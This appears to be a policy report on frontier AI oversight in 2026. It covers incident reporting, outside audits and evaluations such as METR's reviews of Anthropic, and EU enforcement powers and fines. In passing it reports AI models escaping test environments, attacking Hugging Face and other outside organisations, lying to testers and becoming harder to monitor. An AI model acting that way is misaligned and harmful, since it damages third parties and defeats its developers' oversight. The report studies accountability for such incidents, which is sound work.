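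SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but does not protect the developers who file them from penalties. A developer's lawyers may therefore see a voluntary report of a near miss as evidence for a future lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, will not reassure them, since the company had disclosed the incident itself. The comparison with aviation has limits, however, because a tired pilot who misreads a chart has little in common with a company that chose to test dangerous models with weak safeguards. Full immunity for the company would be hard to defend. California could protect prompt and honest reporting of unintended events and still penalise a developer for ignoring known faults.

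The usual objection to a broad definition is that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle, and experience with data protection offers some evidence for this. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches in 2018, the UK regulator received about 500 calls a week. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that in roughly a third of them the organisation decided, after talking to officials, that its breach did not need reporting. Companies had over-reported because they feared being penalised for reporting too little.

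Narrow definitions have failed too. The UK's 2018 rules on the security of essential services required operators to report an incident only if it significantly disrupted the service. An attacker waiting inside a power company's network might cause no disruption, in which case the company would not have had to report the intrusion. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would extend the duty to incidents that are capable of having a significant impact. California's wording, "causing death or bodily injury", leaves a similar gap.

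For AI, the risk of flooding officials with reports depends mainly on how the law treats tests. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a single evaluation may produce thousands of examples. If each were reportable, officials would learn little and developers would have a reason to test less. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is sensible for that reason, but less so once a model reaches a system the developer never authorised it to touch. A definition based on unauthorised access would cover the Hugging Face attack and the escape to GitHub, but not a model that lies to its testers in a closed exercise.

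Judging by the numbers so far, incident reports seem unlikely to overwhelm regulators. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has spoken of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). It is unclear which incidents he counted or over what period, but if all 80 had happened in one year, a regulator would have received fewer than two reports a week, which even a small office could read. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and it has much else to do.

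Two reporting channels would probably work better than one broad duty with a single deadline. Developers would report actual harm, or an attack on someone else's system, within days. They would report less serious events in a short confidential list every few months, perhaps with the summaries of internal risk that large developers already give California. Officials could then look for patterns without treating every entry as an emergency. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must decide early how to sort incident information and must ensure that it receives enough detail on serious incidents.

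Even under a broader definition, developers would not report incidents they never find. Anthropic, for example, missed a break-in from January when it first searched its transcripts. Since California's deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents, for example in news reports and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them.

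### How many reports have governments received?

California has not published a count of incident reports, and the EU's AI Office does not appear to have published one either. California's register of agency reports lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none as filed (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

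The first Californian report may contain very little. It will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed, and the state interprets that category as excluding the Hugging Face attack. Because so few companies train frontier models, the Office may also have to omit most details to keep a developer anonymous. A low number of reported incidents could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that developers failed to notice them, or that developers read the definition narrowly.

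Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The court has yet to test these allegations. If they are accurate, the attorney general still lacks a full list of incidents at one of the largest developers almost a year after SB 53 took effect.

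## Having safety claims checked by outsiders

Officials who suspect that a developer has missed or played down a danger need someone outside the company to examine the evidence. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must already have independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk, except in two cases. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California lets developers decide whether to have outsiders check their work. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026, one of the closest outside examinations of a developer so far, was voluntary.

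### Testing, reviewing and auditing

The company in the earlier example measures whether its model helps people plan the production of a dangerous virus. Outside testers would try to get past the model's filters, or repeat the trial with their own participants. A reviewer would read the company's risk report and ask whether trials with 60 people in each group are enough to justify releasing the model. An auditor would accept the framework's rules as they stand and check that the company ran the second trial, applied the safety margin and had the right executive sign the decision.

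| Check | Access needed | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, including a version with few safeguards; its written reasoning; time and computing power | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, under the conditions of the test |
| Reviewing a risk argument | The unredacted risk report, the data behind it and staff who can explain it | Whether the evidence supports the developer's view of the risk |
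| Auditing compliance | The framework, internal records and the people who made the decisions | Whether the developer did what its framework and the law require |

Audits, attempts to break a model's filters, and reviews of its overall risk check different things, so a developer can pass one and fail another. A company that follows a weak safety framework to the letter would pass an audit of its compliance even if its model were dangerous. If testers fail to break the filters in four weeks, an attacker with more time or different methods might still succeed. A reviewer can judge the risk as a whole, but works mostly from data that the company collected. The value of an "independent review" therefore depends on what the outsiders saw and which question they answered.

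### External evaluators under the EU Code

For each systemic risk, the Code requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories must give them enough access, information, time and computing power. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the test questions.

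One exception is the lighter route for models "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The other applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The biology company might do so by adding a few points to its safety margin.

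A developer should open the call while the model is still training, because the tests may take another 20 business days. The search exception could also make it easy to avoid outside evaluation, since nobody may apply to a company that offers evaluators little time or demands very strict secrecy. The model report must therefore explain why no outsider took part, and the AI Office can question the explanation or run its own evaluation of the model.

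The Code does not require an outsider to review the whole risk argument. The AI Office reads that argument in the model report, but it may not have an independent reviewer's opinion on whether the tests justify the conclusion.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls independent verification the act's significant new requirement. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose yearly revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. It must then hire one every year, although the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

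Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Its report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would still see some of the incident work, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations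 under the act.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. In the biology company, the auditor would check whether the organisation chart gave the chief risk officer the power to delay the release and whether the officer could have done so in practice.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or use the model. An auditor who only reads records could confirm that the company filed a trial report but might not discover that half the participants had dropped out.

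Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The legislature may have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, since the act exempts any they hold from public records requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

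An unfavorable audit does not automatically lead to a fine or stop a release. To seek a fine, the attorney general has to sue, and can do so only for violations the act lists.

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer has no audit done | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| The developer does not publish the report | The same |
| The auditor finds that the developer broke its own framework | No penalty for the finding, but the attorney general can sue over the breach |
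| The auditor finds weak procedures but no breach | Published recommendations, which the developer need not adopt |

Publicity may be the stronger sanction. Customers, investors and insurers will be able to read that a developer did not "substantially" comply, and the developer would find it risky to keep telling them that it follows its framework. The effect depends on how much is redacted, and the developer decides that itself, as in California.

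Skadden suggests a trial audit before the duty begins. For a company that already has a Californian framework, 2027 would be a good year for one, because an auditor could point out promises too vague to check while the company still had time to rewrite them.

### California sets criteria for auditors but requires no audits

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but the final version is far weaker than the one Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025. His version would have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Lawyers for consumers and the state's Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* also recorded that the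 bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the licensed bodies.

A later version would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The Chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The legislature then dropped the commission. The legal presumption had already been removed.

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. These organisations may charge market rates, but no payment may depend on the result.

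Developers do not have to hire an outside auditor. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it gives the developer some evidence of care but does not guarantee protection from liability.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that only registered auditors will then be allowed to conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Read literally, that definition does not include every test of a model or review of a risk report, so an organisation that does only that kind of work might not need to register.

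The two laws could help Illinois, whose act has no procedure for approving or removing auditors. A developer could choose a Californian designee for its Illinois audit. But Illinois's first audits will be due in the same month as California's criteria and a year before its registry, so the early audits will probably go ahead without either.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine its work several times in 2026, on terms that changed during the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessed the risk that AI agents inside the four companies might operate outside their developers' control.

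In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

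In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

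The new terms did not yet apply to a review that METR published five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

METR's study of the pace of research went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

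In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

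Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

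The public sentence therefore described the central estimate accurately, but it gave readers a false sense of distance from the line. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have reached that judgement.

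Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help competitors. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

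Readers still had to take much of the finding on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the finding to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might fully automate AI research in less than a year. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but sceptics could not examine that evidence to test Mowshowitz's reading.

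These reviews are good evidence that an outside reviewer can publicly disagree with a developer that admits it voluntarily. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November, and Anthropic allowed both. But Anthropic decided whom to admit, what they could see and how much they could publish, and another developer could allow far less. Publication was also slow, with METR's judgement on the July models appearing almost four months later.

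An Illinois-style audit would not have solved the redaction problem, because the state also gets a redacted copy. If Anthropic's evidence would help competitors, the better remedy is to let a regulator read all of it in confidence. The regulator could then tell the public whether the redactions were justified and whether it agreed with METR.

### Testing by the American and British governments

Government institutes can use classified knowledge, such as details of nuclear weapons, that most private evaluators are not allowed to see. In August 2024, an institute in the US Department of Commerce signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical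 weapons.

Such tests can lead to quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos 5.2, relies on developers' agreement and has no power to demand access to a model or block a release. CAISI's arrangements with developers are also voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could decline to take part next time. In September 2026, OpenAI was still urging Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, Xinhua reports.

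The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would give CAISI a statutory basis and have it license private auditors. Neither institute currently audits whether a developer follows its own framework.

### Too few evaluators

Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted their letter in *SB 813* (2026), thought this lack of a framework explained why several California bills had lost their audit requirements.

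There are too few outside experts to check developers' safety claims. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the role, and its team examining Anthropic was indeed tiny compared with the company. The same experts also work with both developers and governments. METR has worked with five large developers and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Three people who worked on the *Trust but Verify* report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have since taken jobs elsewhere, one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services.

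However, firms have little reason to train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois gave them 18 months between signing its act and requiring the first audits. Auditing compliance also takes fewer rare skills than testing a model for biological dangers, so an accounting firm could check records and approvals and hire a few specialists for the rest. This would be a reasonable start, provided nobody presents such an audit as a finding that the model is safe.

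### Paying the auditor, and other ties

An auditor who depends on a company for future fees has a reason to be lenient. In the best-known case, from financial auditing, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also moved the power to hire auditors from management to a committee of the board, and created a body to inspect audit firms.

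Illinois has adopted only part of this. Its act forbids financial interests and payment by result, but does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling other services to the developer. It also does not require anyone to inspect the auditors' work. The phrase "financial interest" may be hard to apply. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. It is unclear whether a court would regard such a partnership as a financial interest, so a cautious developer would choose an auditor with which it has no partnership.

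METR relies on donations instead of fees, and it discloses conflicts that it cannot remove. Gyges objects that it has ties other than money. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. He also notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. The objection about access is stronger, since a law could fix that problem without requiring researchers in a small field to cut their social ties. California's pending AB 1, which proposes embedded evaluators, would be one such law.

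Changing who pays may do more than banning particular ties. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic has itself proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its act, so it could collect audit fees in a similar way.

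### Auditing without agreed standards

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards for frontier AI safety. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two laws for this reason, warning that a state regime would fragment standards still being developed elsewhere. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic concern that developers do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She considers outside checks valuable but fears that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it.

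Cotra's argument applies mainly to reviews of risk arguments, where experts can read the same evidence and disagree. It is weaker against compliance audits, because an auditor can check facts, such as whether the biology company ran its second trial, without a theory of how dangerous the model is.

Financial auditing also suggests that a duty to be audited can come before agreed standards. In 1933, the United States began requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited, before accountants had agreed on a full set of standards. Five years later, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. The auditors had examined the paperwork but had not inspected the stock or asked customers to confirm their debts. The profession then made both steps normal practice. AI auditors could apply this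 lesson without waiting for a scandal by rerunning a sample of a developer's tests instead of only reading the results.

### Keeping what outsiders see secure

Every outsider with access to unreleased models or training methods is another possible target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

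Good procedures reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the developer's own computers, so the most sensitive files stay there.

These precautions make audits harder to check. An auditor who may not take notes or keep copies cannot easily defend a finding that the developer disputes a year later, and another auditor cannot trace how the finding was reached. A developer could instead keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined, along with the auditor's notes, and open it only if the auditor or the attorney general asks. Illinois already requires developers to keep the unredacted report, but not the evidence behind it.

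## Answering a regulator's requests and facing penalties

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. By contrast, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, require changes, and fine developers that refuse. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office says its informal talks with developers may intensify now that it has formal powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If talks don't settle its concerns, it can send a formal request for information.

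*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act already requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

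If a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the EU countries. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, without first finding the developer's answers inadequate.

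The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lists the access that the Commission can require: model weights, source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so the developer can't learn the test questions. Anthropic chose to give METR "employee-like access" in October, but the Commission can order a developer to provide it.

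The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. In a field this small, a ban might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is justified.

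The Commission can then require changes. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall without evaluating the model, though a court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

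The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 requires the Commission only to set procedural arrangements and safeguards. A developer might therefore challenge the Commission's right to give itself this power.

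A developer whose model has systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce that risk during talks with the Commission, which can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks its commitments or the measures do not work, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

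Suppose the AI Office has doubts about the company that tested whether its model helps people plan the production of a virus. It might first ask for the results of every trial, including any the company left out of its report. If the reply is evasive, the Office could run its own trial with the safeguards off. If the effect is much larger than the company reported, the Commission could ask the company to block more biology questions. The company could also offer to do so during the talks, and the Commission could make the offer binding.

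### How the Commission reaches a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that has broken the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a required measure or refused access to a model. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

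Lawfare states that a lower cap on fines, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, applies to developers that ignore information requests or refuse access. The text of Article 101 as at 27 July 2026 contains no such cap. The figures match Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

A lower cap on fines for hiding a violation would reward concealment. If that cap were 1% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk up to €400 million for hiding a violation and up to €1.2 billion for the violation itself. Under the actual text, the maximum is €1.2 billion in both cases.

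Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The developer can now see a redacted version of the Commission's file, but only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted version. They must not share its contents with the developer, so a company may have to defend itself against some evidence that its own engineers cannot read.

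The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years after a violation to impose a fine, counted from the day the violation ends if it is continuing. Every request for information or invitation to formal talks restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

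### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) places the requests in the week of 9 September, but it summarises press coverage and may have copied "this week" from an older article. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in the original report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

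The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. The title could also mislead a competition lawyer, because under EU competition law a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without risking a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such exception.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by the time it published. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A developer that received no request may therefore have already answered the Commission's questions informally.

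According to Nemko Digital's summary, the Commission asked about several parts of safety work:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, including against theft by other AI systems;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, written the documentation and, if necessary, appointed an EU representative.

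More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, which also covered the public summary of training content. These requests may have prompted some of the summaries that appeared later in the year.

Neither the Commission nor the developers appear to have published any answers to the August requests.

### Preparing an answer

Wilson Sonsini advises developers to decide in advance who will handle a request, who will check the facts and when lawyers will review the reply. They should also make sure their documents are consistent. If the copyright policy says the company's crawler obeys robots.txt and the technical documentation describes a crawler that ignores it, the Commission will probably ask about the difference.

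Suppose the AI Office asks the biology company to list every recommendation from its outside evaluators and explain what it did about each. The evaluators made nine recommendations, of which the company has adopted six, rejected two and not yet decided on one. If the company described only the six it adopted, everything it said might be true, but the answer would be incomplete. The Commission could fine the company for that, even if it had good reasons for not adopting the other three.

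A better entry for a rejected recommendation might read: "The evaluators advised us to block all questions about growing viruses in cell cultures. We did not do this, because vaccine researchers need the information. We limited detailed answers to verified researchers instead. We have not yet tested how easily someone could fake the verification." The last sentence reveals a weakness, but it protects the company from being accused later of misleading the regulator.

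A company's submission counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, which may be later than the day the company sends it. A file counts as not received if it does not open or the Commission cannot verify its electronic signature. The Commission must give the company a chance to correct the problem. A company that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. Sending the files several days early would avoid most of these problems.

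### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had already read documents that both companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient.

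The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These questions go beyond the two known cases, so a company that has found other incidents in its records would have to disclose them or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

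California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If OpenAI answered the Commission the same way, the Commission could fine it without first proving that the attack broke the law.

The EU has not yet imposed a fine or opened formal proceedings under these powers. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

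The main legal question is whether the Act applies when a model escapes from a test environment. Euronews raises it in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on the answer. The Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests when their models escaped. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Commission has no power over an experiment, even one that damages another company.

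According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could avoid this problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is more convincing for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, which reproduced one of the exploits, than for the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI already had a duty to assess the risks of a model it was selling, and that model's behavior in a test is evidence of those risks. For a model that never reached the market, the Commission would have to show that the Act covers the company's internal use.

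The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August. The implementing regulation does not specify whether the Commission may fine a developer for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment or security continued afterwards.

### Developers that did not sign the Code

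OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, so signing does not protect a developer from questions. But Lawfare reports that in its guidelines the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and tells other developers to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail.

Meta is the best-known developer that refused to sign the Code. It argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories justify their own approach with a "gap analysis", which compares their measures with those in the Code.

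For example, if Meta's own procedure allowed ten days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, instead of the Code's five, Meta would have to explain why ten days was soon enough. A signatory that follows the Code's deadline can just cite the Code. Meta is free to design its own procedure, but it has more to prove for each measure that differs from the Code's.

Signing the Code can also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting the amount. This will presumably reduce the fine for a signatory that made a serious effort to comply, but one that knowingly broke its commitments might get little credit for signing.

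Treating signatories differently from other developers puts pressure on developers to sign a code that is officially voluntary. Some pressure is hard to avoid, because the AI Office already knows what signatories have promised but has to find out what other developers do, and asking them extra questions is a reasonable way to do that. Larger fines for refusing to sign would be much harder to justify if the developer's own measures worked as well as the code's.

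The Commission has not said whether Meta received any of the August requests, so it is too early to tell how much heavier the supervision of non-signatories will be in practice.

### What a violation can cost

The maximum fine in the EU follows a simple rule:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. Above that, the maximum fine rises with turnover.

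| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

Even a small developer can be fined up to €15 million, which could ruin it. For most other violations of the AI Act, fines on small companies are capped at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101 has no such rule for developers of general-purpose models. A small developer has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate, and on the courts. Lawfare calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. The EU's data protection and online platform laws have higher caps, at 4% and 6% of turnover respectively.

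The penalties in the American state laws do not grow with the developer's revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |
| California SB 53 | $1 million for each violation, depending on severity | Attorney general, through the courts |
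| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through the courts |

California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that neglects its lighter duties.

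SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. Such a company would have to commit at least 1,200 violations to face $1.2 billion in penalties. The vetoed SB 1047 would instead have tied the penalty to the cost of the computing used for training.

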